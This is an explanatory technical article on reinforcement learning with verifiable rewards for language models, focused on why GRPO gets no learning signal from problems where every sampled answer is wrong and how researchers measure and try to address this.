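# Reinforcement learning when a language model never samples a correct answer

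## What happens when every sampled answer is wrong?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training then makes attempts like the right ones more probable. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, describes it as the standard tool for improving the reasoning of language models in both fields. Qu, Setlur and colleagues note in *POPE* (2026) that relatively small models that learn to write longer chains of reasoning in this way can outperform much larger models that had no such training.

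The method depends on the model sometimes writing a correct answer. On the hardest training problems it may never do so, and the usual algorithms then compute no update from them. Progress on these problems would often be the most valuable, since the model already handles the others.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt, usually written π. The model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine that distribution, and training changes them. The *base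 model* is the model before reinforcement learning begins, though it may already have had extensive training of other kinds.

A *rollout* is one complete sampled attempt at a problem, including the reasoning. The *verifier* is the program that grades rollouts, returning 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The *success rate*, p, is the probability that a single rollout on a given problem is correct. It depends on both the model and the problem, and it changes as the model trains. The same integral may have a p of 0.9 for one model and 0.0001 for another.

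A related quantity, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries on average (p = 0.001) has a pass@8 of 0.8% but a pass@1000 of 63%.

### How GRPO turns marks into an update

Most research on unsolved problems starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second neural network to estimate the reward the policy can expect on a prompt, and compares each rollout's reward with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of rollouts on the same problem. In the original experiments, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8%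 to 51.7% on the benchmark where it had scored lowest.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, walks through a training step in the order in which the software performs it. The trainer draws a batch of problems. For each one the current policy writes a group of G rollouts (8 to 16 in Verma's reference settings), and the software records the probability of every token it drew. The verifier marks the rollouts. The trainer then converts the marks into *advantages*, which measure how much better each rollout scored than its group's average. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula as

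A_i = (r_i − average of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

where r_i is the mark of rollout i and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Then comes the change to the parameters. For every rollout y_i the trainer computes ∇ log π(y_i), the direction in which to nudge the parameters so as to make that rollout more probable. It multiplies the direction by the advantage and adds up the results:

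update ∝ A_1 ∇ log π(y_1) + … + A_G ∇ log π(y_G)

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Real implementations also limit how far a token's probability can move from its value at sampling. That limit applies to a factor that multiplies the advantage, so it has no effect when the advantage is zero. After the update, the changed policy generates new rollouts and the loop repeats. Researchers call this training *on-policy* because the model learns only from text it has just sampled.

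### One group of eight, by hand

Suppose G is 8 and exactly one rollout is correct. The marks are one 1 and seven 0s, so their average is 0.125. The correct rollout is 0.875 above the average and each wrong one is 0.125 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √(0.125 × 0.875) or about 0.331, gives an advantage of about +2.65 for the correct rollout and −0.38 for each wrong one. The update therefore pushes the model towards the correct rollout much more strongly than it pushes it away from any single wrong one.

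With four successes out of eight, each success would have an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If a fraction f of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), and Beliaev points out that this grows without limit as successes become rarer. A single success among 64 rollouts would have an advantage of 7.9. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, partly to avoid such extremes. In those variants, a single success in a group of eight has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125.

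If all eight rollouts fail, the average is 0, every mark equals the average, and each advantage is (0 − 0)/(0 + ε) = 0. All eight attempts, perhaps thousands of tokens each, then have zero weight in the sum. This is an *all-wrong group*. The variants without the division also give zero advantages, since their numerator is zero too. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) is named after this effect and derives the same result for a group in which every rollout is correct. An all-correct group does little harm because the model can already solve the problem. In an all-wrong group the verifier's marks are just as accurate, but GRPO uses only comparisons between rollouts, and identical marks provide none.

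Under GRPO, giving wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0 changes nothing. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper about simulating online shoppers' behaviour, proves that adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant does not change the standardized advantages. If eight sampled answers all receive −1, their average is also −1, so subtracting it from each reward still gives zero.

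Suppose, then, that the trainer skips the subtraction and simply multiplies the direction of every failed rollout by −1. All eight rollouts become less probable and the parameters do move. To see where they move on average, sum over every answer y that the policy could have written, weighting each by its probability:

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first equality holds because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π. The rest follows because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. When p is zero, every rollout gets the same −1, so the expected update is −1 times zero. The update from an actual group of eight is noise around that zero. It shifts probability from the eight sampled answers to other wrong answers, and the noise from the next group points in a different direction.

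A little practical evidence suggests that this noise is worth avoiding. The full formula in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a term of this kind, which pushes all rollouts down equally when none succeeds. The published algorithm drops the term in that case, and the paper reports that this works better. However, some methods do train on failures alone, with weights that differ from token to token.

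### The odds of seeing a success

With marks of 0 and 1, only a group that contains both outcomes has non-zero advantages, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out in a pair of propositions. All G rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

which is largest at p = 0.5 and, as Xia and colleagues note, comes close to Gp when p is small. For groups of eight it works out as follows.

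| Success rate p | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Average number of groups until one is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.0000059 | 0.005% | about 21,000 |

The last row describes a hypothetical problem whose solution takes ten steps. The model has a 0.3 chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Then p is 0.3^10, or about six in a million, so the model produces a correct rollout about once in 169,000 attempts. With eight rollouts per pass through the data, training would need about 21,000 passes to produce one success on average. The plain GRPO runs in Beliaev's equal-compute comparison complete one pass.

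Larger groups do not reduce the compute needed per success. A mixed group is eight times as likely with 64 rollouts as with 8, but takes eight times as much compute to sample. The verifier also gives every failed rollout the same 0, however close it came to a correct answer. On this problem, seven rollouts in ten go wrong at the first step, and about one in 73,000 gets nine steps right and fails on the tenth.

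### A gradient that shrinks with the success rate

The table covers the case where the model could sample a correct answer but the group doesn't contain one. Unlimited computing would fix this whenever p is above zero, but a different obstacle would remain.

Imagine a trainer that could average over every possible rollout and so follow the exact gradient of p, with no sampling error. By elementary calculus ∇ log p is ∇p divided by p, and therefore

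∇p = p ∇ log p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that ∇ log p equals the average of ∇ log π(y) over the correct rollouts only. It is the direction that makes correct answers more probable, and it is not small. But the exact gradient of p is ∇ log p multiplied by p, which scales it to a thousandth of its size at p = 0.001 and to six millionths for the ten-step problem. The softmax function that produces token probabilities never returns an exact zero, so p is seldom exactly zero either, but a p of 10^−30 makes the update effectively zero.

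The ten-step problem shows why the gradient shrinks. Suppose training raises the chance of getting one step right from 0.3 to 0.4. The success rate p rises only from 5.9 to 7.9 in a million, because the other nine steps must still succeed. If every step already had a 0.8 chance, the same gain of 0.1 on one step would raise p from 0.107 to 0.121, an increase nearly seven thousand times as large. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified task in which a model must travel from a start to a goal. If every training example starts at a distance proportional to the problem's size n, the exact gradient shrinks exponentially in n.

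In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had already proved a more general result for any bounded reward. They bound the exact gradient on a prompt by a multiple of the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. With marks of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which goes to zero along with p. The identity above is tighter for such marks, because the gradient falls in proportion to p while the general bound falls only with the cube root of p. A related result covers PPO, so the problem is not specific to GRPO's group average.

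Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, both small, old models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the seven, the models' outputs for many prompts earned low rewards on average, with little variation between them, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Further controlled experiments ruled out insufficient exploration as an explanation, and vanishing gradients still made learning extremely slow. These experiments separate the effect of vanishing gradients from the effect of failing to sample a good answer.

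Rescaling does little to make up for the small gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which the easier problems dominate. Razin and colleagues used Adam throughout and the effect persisted. GRPO divides by the standard deviation for each problem separately, which addresses the difficulty more directly but helps only a little. In a group of eight, the smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.331, so the division can enlarge an update at most about threefold, while the shortfall at p = 0.001 is a thousandfold.

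A more direct fix is to maximize log p instead of p, which removes the factor of p from the gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes this objective, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it weights each problem's gradient by 1/p, so problems with rare successes count for more. In practice, the trainer adds up the directions of the correct rollouts and divides by the number of correct rollouts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning divides by the number of all rollouts. A single success among eight rollouts therefore gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/8.

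The cure stops where the successes stop. With no correct rollout there is nothing to average, and the algorithm sets the update to zero. The mathematics of the method makes the limit precise. The gradient of log p equals an infinite sum,

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

and N rollouts can recover only the first N terms, while the information about rare successes sits further along. Reweighting thus deals with the shrinking gradient and leaves the sampling failure as it was.

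### What is left of the update

Many implementations of GRPO add a penalty to the loss for drifting from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and does not depend on the verifier's marks. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on models that operate phone apps, shows that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the KL penalty is the only term left in the GRPO objective. With this penalty, an all-wrong group therefore only pulls the policy back towards the reference model. On the first step this pull is zero, because the policy has not yet drifted.

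Qu and colleagues omit the penalty by default, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, a group of answers that are all wrong contributes nothing.

According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates lose their effect. Verma writes that if the loss consists only of the reward term, it sits at exactly zero, which a careful observer will notice, but a KL term can keep the loss changing for reasons unrelated to learning. He recommends recording the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, with separate counts for all-wrong and all-right groups.

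Since all-wrong groups yield no update, common recipes discard them. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced dynamic sampling, in which the trainer discards any group whose rollouts all have the same mark and draws another problem, until the batch holds only mixed groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* writes this rule as a constraint on the objective, requiring the number of correct rollouts to be greater than 0 and less than G. The rule is meant to make training more efficient. If twenty of the thirty-two problems in a batch give unanimous groups, only twelve shape the update, which makes the gradient estimate noisier. Refilling the batch fixes this but requires more sampling. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several such schemes, some of which filter the data while others rebuild the advantages so that they do not collapse.

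Discarding the group has no immediate effect on the hard problem, because the group's contribution was already zero. Beliaev observes that filtering cannot produce a correct rollout where the model has none. Over a whole run, however, the sampling budget goes to problems of middling difficulty, and Qu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the model gets better at easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. Verma adds that the supply of useful problems shrinks as the model masters more of them, since it then answers those correctly every time and still gets every answer to the hardest problems wrong. The reward curve then flattens, which an observer can easily mistake for the end of learning. From that point, p can change on an unsolved problem only as a by-product of updates on other problems, which share the same parameters.

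### Two runs that stayed at zero

In Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the base model, the training set had no easier version of it, and every answer in every group was wrong from the first step. Before launching a run, he now decides how many steps he will allow without a single mixed group before he stops it. His summary of the run doesn't name the task or the model, so it is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a test of it.

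Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) deliberately produced the same situation in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a simple task on star graphs. A star graph has a central node with several branches, each a plain chain of nodes. The prompt lists the connections as pairs of numbers in scrambled order and identifies the centre and the node at the tip of one branch. The model must give the path between the two. In a small graph with three branches of length three, the answer might be 4, 2, 7. A person would start at the tip and follow the only connection leading back at each step until reaching the centre. The hard version has ten branches of length ten.

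The task suits the question because its difficulty is adjustable and it requires no outside knowledge. Picking a branch at random and copying it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so a success rate near zero suggests that the model cannot yet trace a long branch reliably, let alone search among branches.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that omit division by the standard deviation. They used five rollouts per problem, up to 4,096 tokens per rollout and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Each experiment ran for at most 1,000 iterations or 24 hours on four H100 GPUs. This plain training worked on graphs with three branches of length three, where the base model's success rate was about 20%, and on graphs with five branches of length five. On the ten-by-ten graphs, the reward stayed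 at zero throughout training, as did the success rate on unseen test graphs.

The same model learns the ten-by-ten task when the researchers change the training data but not the algorithm, so its size does not prevent it from learning the task. These results all come from one model and one puzzle. Prakash and Buvanesh expect other models to behave the same way on tasks that are hard enough for them, but they leave open how far the findings apply to mathematics and programming.

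## How can one tell a success rate of zero from a very low one?

Sampling alone can never prove that a problem's success rate is zero. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 will usually give eight failures out of eight, just as one with a rate of zero will. The difference matters in training because enough rollouts will eventually produce a success at a rate of 0.001 but not at zero. Researchers therefore work with *zero-success problems*, meaning problems with no correct rollout in a stated number of samples. The number is part of the definition because a problem with no success in 8 samples may have several in 128.

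### What a run of failures rules out

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any p above the bound would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. The table gives the exact bounds and the chance that all n attempts fail when p = 0.005.

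| Samples, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of this result if p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 96% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 85% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 28% |
| 800 | 0.37% | 1.8% |

A model with a success rate of p = 0.005 solves the problem once in 200 tries on average. A screening test with 128 samples would record no success about half the time. A training run that visits the problem 100 times with groups of eight draws 800 rollouts. Even if p never changes, the chance of at least one success is 98%, and GRPO can then learn from a group that contains both correct and incorrect answers. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one chance success, after which learning picked up quickly.

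The bound describes one problem tested once. If p is 2.3% for each of 10,000 problems, the model will fail all 128 attempts on about 500 of them. A hard set built by screening a large pool can therefore include many problems that the model solves occasionally but happened to fail during screening. The model will solve some of these in the next round of samples, even without further training.

One can estimate p instead of bounding it. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a method that varies the number of rollouts per problem. It initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n rollouts, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 10% after eight failures and 0.8% after 128. The initial assumption is a convention and probably too optimistic for olympiad mathematics, but it keeps the estimate above zero when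 a short run of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible.

The same method checks whether a success rate of zero is real by sampling more. It gives each problem eight rollouts, then gives those with no success two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the proportion of problems in the batch with at least one success by 26%. The model could already solve these additional problems, but eight samples were too few to show it.

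### The hard set in POPE

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) is Qu and colleagues' method of training with partial solutions in the prompt. To test it on problems where ordinary training would struggle, they drew candidate math problems from DAPO-Math-17K, AceReason and the harder levels of OmniMath. They kept the 256 problems for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, gave no correct answer in 128 samples of up to 32,000 tokens each. The paper's appendix doesn't give the number of candidates screened, which would help readers judge how many problems entered the set by chance.

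The filter is strict compared with the eight rollouts of a normal training group, but the base model still scores above zero on the set.

| Model | pass@1 on the hard set | pass@16 on the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| After plain reinforcement learning on the hard set | 13.55% | 32.89% |

The base model's scores must come from fresh samples, because the 128 samples used to select the problems contain no correct answers by definition. On fresh samples, the model was right about once in 175 attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, it would solve about 19 of the 256 problems on average.

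Qu and colleagues then trained the model on these problems with ordinary GRPO, without hints or easier problems, and it solved about a third of them within 16 tries. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment with ten-by-ten star graphs, however, plain training never produced any reward. The model could already solve some of Qu and colleagues' problems on rare occasions before this training, though researchers may call the problems in both experiments unsolvable.

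Qu and colleagues say POPE solves problems that "remain unsolvable with standard RL". Their own scores support a weaker claim for much of the set, that the base model failed 128 times and plain training makes progress slowly. Whether a low success rate p matters depends on how many rollouts training draws. The POPE settings list 1,000 training steps, a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per prompt. If the batch size counts problems, the model attempted each hard problem about 1,000 times, which gives a 95% chance of at least one success if p is 0.3%, and a higher chance if p is larger.

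The averages are not enough to determine how many of the 256 problems had a p of exactly zero at the start. If a fifth of them had a p of 2.85% and the rest had a p of zero, the set's pass@1 and pass@16 would match the base model's. Many smoother mixtures would match as well. The paper also reports that sufficiently long plain training yields reward on about 6% of the hard problems. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because a model that solves only 6% of a set cannot average 13.55% on it. The 6% figure may describe an earlier stage of training.

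On other sets of problems screened for zero successes, plain training has done worse, making almost no progress. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,969 problems from the MATH dataset that had produced no correct rollout after one pass of GRPO. With plain GRPO, the reward on these problems stayed close to zero. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, collected 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never solved during an earlier training run and trained the model only on those, with 32 rollouts per problem. A few turned out to be solvable, but the model's average over six benchmarks rose only from 53.3% to 54.1%. Longer training made it worse, which Liao and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the few problems that gave any reward.

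### Zeros that come from the test

Both of those experiments used short token limits, which can produce zeros by themselves. If a model runs out of tokens before it writes its answer, the verifier returns 0 even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. When Liao and colleagues evaluated the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 52.1% with 8,192 tokens per answer and 30.8% with 2,048. Agrawal and colleagues allowed their smaller model only 512 tokens per answer during training.

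Qu and colleagues found that problems that look hard only because responses are truncated are often easy to train on, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning. They therefore allowed rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens when screening problems. Screening with a tight token limit will let in many such problems, and almost any training method will then appear to have solved them.

Answer format causes similar errors. Mathematics verifiers usually look for the final answer in a marked box, so a correct number outside the box may receive no reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used a looser rule that accepts a response if any boxed expression in it matches the reference answer. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. They conclude that part of the gain from short training runs comes from learning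 to present answers in the expected form rather than learning to solve new problems. A drawback of the looser rule is that a response with three different boxed guesses gets three chances to be right.

Sampling settings can make p exactly zero. Chen and colleagues drew their evaluation samples with nucleus sampling, a common method, at a threshold of 0.95. At each position, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, and never draws the others. If every correct solution needs at least one excluded token, no amount of sampling will produce a success. The same model could still solve the problem occasionally when sampling from its full distribution.

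Wrong reference answers are harder to detect. If the answer key contains a mistake, the verifier gives correct solutions a 0, and the measured p is the rate at which the model reproduces the mistake. Drawing more samples doesn't reveal the problem. A hard set may also contain a larger share of wrong keys than the collection it came from, because screening removes problems with correct keys that the model can solve and keeps those where correct answers score 0.

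Researchers can reduce the risk by checking the answer key against a stronger model. Liao and colleagues started with 94,000 problems that had worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and removed those whose solutions failed an automatic check, which left 64,000. This filter removes many problems with wrong answer keys or with answers that the checking software cannot read. It also removes problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, some of which may be the hard problems a researcher wants to keep.

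### Right answers for wrong reasons

The verifier can also count a lucky guess as a success. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess is right once in a thousand tries. Over 256 tries, the chance of at least one correct guess is 23%. A model that can narrow the answer down to a dozen plausible values will almost certainly guess the right one in that many tries. A high pass@k at large k is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a way to solve the problem.

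Lucky answers also affect training, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this can reinforce shortcuts that keep the answers right without improving the reasoning.

POPE's appendix contains a correct answer with almost no argument behind it. The problem asks for the smallest possible size of a set of distinct real numbers in which every element is the sum of k others. The printed human solution gives k + 4, but it never chooses the numbers in the set and dismisses smaller sizes in a single sentence. A verifier that compares only final answers would mark this solution correct.

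A higher pass@1 makes pure guessing less likely, since a model that has learned a method should succeed far more often than chance. But on training problems, the model may have learned only the answer after many visits. Scores on unseen problems help to rule this out. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, plain training on the hard set also raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025, a competition not in the training set, from 52.99% to 63.79%, though pass@1 rose only from 29.06% to 31.04%. So at least part of what the model learned was useful beyond the 256 training problems.

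### How common are zero-success problems?

Zero-reward problems are common enough to take up a large part of training compute, although their reported share depends heavily on the model, the number of attempts and the token limit. Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced a correct rollout for fewer than half the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, given 32 tries per problem and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Agrawal and colleagues counted zero-reward problems for two older models before and after one pass of GRPO. Their training settings specify eight samples per problem, with up to 512 tokens per answer for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger.

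| Model | Problems | No correct rollout before training | After one pass of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO-Math | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO-Math | 79.2% | 77.5% |

One pass barely reduces the shares. But after eight failures the success rate p could still be as high as 31%, and many answers may have hit the token limit, so the table probably overstates how many problems these models cannot solve.

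Liao and colleagues instead counted the problems that a model never solved at any point in training. Under plain GRPO, these made up 40.2% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their main runs used the same 15,000 problems for all three models, so the wide range comes from differences between the models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics.

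These counts also come from few attempts per problem. The main runs lasted 500 steps with 128 problems per step, so each problem got about 34 rollouts, or 17 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose groups were half the size. Before training, the corresponding shares were 56.9%, 29.8% and 21.8%. Training accounts for some of the fall, but repeated attempts would produce new successes even if the model never changed.

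Zhang and colleagues found that more than 35% of problems gave no learning signal during training runs with 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. At that rate, filling a batch with useful problems requires sampling about 1.5 times as many problems. When they drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, much larger models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4, also got all eight wrong on some problems.

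They then asked whether the share of all-wrong problems is related to performance. At a series of checkpoints, they compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO and divided each version's test score by the higher of the two scores. The share of all-wrong problems correlated at −0.86 with this relative score. This does not establish that unsolved problems hold a model back, because a better model leaves fewer problems unsolved regardless of what made it better, and successive checkpoints from one run are not independent observations.

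### When does an unsolved problem count as solved?

A remedy for all-wrong groups should leave the model able to solve the problem by itself, so the test must use *unguided* attempts, with only the original problem in the prompt. A rising reward during training is not enough evidence of this if the model had a hint, because a hint makes the problem easier.

The test also needs fresh samples from both the trained model and the base model. Chen and colleagues took problems that their base model had failed 256 times and sampled each one another 256 times at every stage of training. Some were then solved. They present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, and they include an analysis of sampling noise. But even with no learning, a problem with p = 0.003 has a 46% chance of failing all 256 initial samples and a 54% chance of at least one success in the next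 256. Resampling the base model directly measures how many of the failed problems would be solved by chance.

A study comparing two models must give both the same number of attempts, k, and state that number. The POPE base model solves 0.57% of the hard set at k = 1 and 7.42% at k = 16, so comparing results at different values of k could make an unchanged model appear to have improved thirteenfold. The token limit, sampling settings and rule for reading answers must also match.

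Equal compute is just as important, since extra rollouts will find rare successes without any new method. Matching the number of training steps does not guarantee equal compute. Liao and colleagues' full method, which generates hints when a group fails and then samples again, took 2.3 times as long to train as plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To be fair, a comparison would give plain GRPO the same extra time, for example by drawing larger groups or training for more steps.

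Finally, the study needs a control run that applies plain reinforcement learning to the same problems. If the remedy is compared only with the untrained model, it gets credit for gains that plain reinforcement learning would also produce. On POPE's hard set, plain reinforcement learning raises pass@16 from 7.42% to 32.89%, so a remedy has to beat the higher figure.

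## Does more random exploration find a first success?

Plain training gets its first success on a hard problem by luck, so an obvious remedy is to make that success more likely. The trainer can draw more samples, make each one more random, or reward the model for uncertain or unusual output. These methods, known as *exploration*, need no worked solutions and no second model. They have long been used in games and robotics, where programs that start with no knowledge still find rewards by chance.

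### Paying for more attempts

A first success takes 1/p rollouts on average, or about 169,000 for the ten-step problem described earlier. If each rollout ran to 16,384 tokens, the limit in Qu and colleagues' training runs, the model would write about 2.8 billion tokens to get one correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues give extra rollouts to the problems that fail at first, which helps a little. They average 16 rollouts per problem and hold half in reserve. If 35% of the problems in a batch fail in their first 8 rollouts, the reserve allows about 23 more for each of them. A problem with p = 0.001 still has only a 3% chance of a success in all 31 rollouts.

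In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With 512 rollouts its mathematics scores rose again, while continued training with 16 made them worse. If each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a group of 512 contains a success 40% of the time and a group of 16 only 1.6% of the time. The larger groups also used the hardware better, which nearly doubled the number of samples generated per hour, but a first success still takes 1/p rollouts on average.

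Their gains are in benchmark scores, which don't show whether any problem went from no successes to at least one. The training software still discards a problem if all 512 rollouts fail. The accompanying simulation doesn't test the hard case either, because 10,000 of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary are correct, so even a uniformly random draw is correct about 8% of the time.

*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) reports more modest gains on ordinary benchmarks. Going from 1 to 64 rollouts per problem raised test accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points across six model-dataset pairs. The smallest gain, from 19% to 23%, came from an OLMo model on the MATH dataset, where the simplest form of training had brought no improvement. These figures are also averages, and a model that scores 19% already has many successes.

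*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) tests this directly on a hard set of problems with no correct answer in 64 samples. Plain GRPO on that set brought little or no improvement. By the same 95% bound as before, the success rate on such a problem could still be as high as 4.6%, so more samples may well have produced correct answers to some of them.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature, T, controls how random each draw is. Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so rare tokens are drawn more often.

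Suppose a solution depends on one unlikely token with a probability of 1%, and the only alternative has 99%. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the unlikely token's probability to 4.5%, but it also lowers the probability of each routine token, such as a digit the model must copy, from 99% to 95.5%. With 100 routine tokens, the chance of getting everything right falls from 0.37% to 0.05%. The higher temperature helps only if the solution has fewer than about 42 routine tokens. Many tokens in a real solution are more certain than 99%, so their probabilities fall less, but rollouts can run to thousands of tokens.

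Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, that because the samples are independent, many of them may repeat the same idea in different words, and each repetition uses a verifier call. Qu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 in all their experiments, so their results on hard problems are not direct evidence about higher temperatures.

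### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

Unlike temperature, which changes how the software samples from the model, an *entropy bonus* changes the model itself. Entropy, −Σ π log π summed over the possible next tokens, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The trainer adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective, which pushes the model towards less certain predictions.

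An entropy bonus still produces an update when every answer in a group is wrong, because it doesn't depend on the verifier's scores. For the same reason, it doesn't indicate which tokens would lead to a correct answer. At the extreme, a model that chose uniformly among 128,000 tokens would write any given ten-token phrase about once in 10^51 attempts.

Qu and colleagues tested a bonus of this kind, together with a KL penalty, by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on POPE's hard set. During training they tracked the fraction of problems with at least one correct answer in eight rollouts of up to about 16,000 tokens. That fraction stayed close to that of plain training throughout. Entropy rose sharply early in the run, and the model never recovered. A smaller bonus might have avoided this, but it still would not have steered the model toward correct answers.

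Researchers have also tried loosening a limit on how fast tokens can gain probability. GRPO and PPO divide each token's current probability by its probability at sampling, and *clip* the ratio. In a correct rollout, training stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token sampled at a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one sampled at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. This most restricts the improbable tokens that a rare success is likely to contain, so DAPO sets the upper limit further from 1 than the lower limit, a change known as *clip-higher*.

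A looser clip cannot produce the first success, because a group of all-wrong answers has no positive advantages for the clip to limit. It could only help the model learn faster from a success that has already happened, and it did not do so in Qu and colleagues' runs. The model solved no more problems than with the entropy bonus, and entropy rose again, even though this time the objective did not reward it. The outcome was also very sensitive to the exact clipping limit.

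They attribute the rising entropy to the size of the update. A rare correct rollout contains tokens to which the model gave very little probability. A loose clip allows a large shift of probability onto those tokens, but the trainer takes only one or a few gradient steps on each rollout. Those steps reduce the probability of the outputs the model used to favour without making the new solution dominant.

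For example, a two-token distribution of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.056 nats. If training shifts the probabilities to 80% and 20%, the entropy rises to 0.50 nats, about nine times as high. If training continues until they reach 1% and 99%, the entropy falls back to 0.056 nats.

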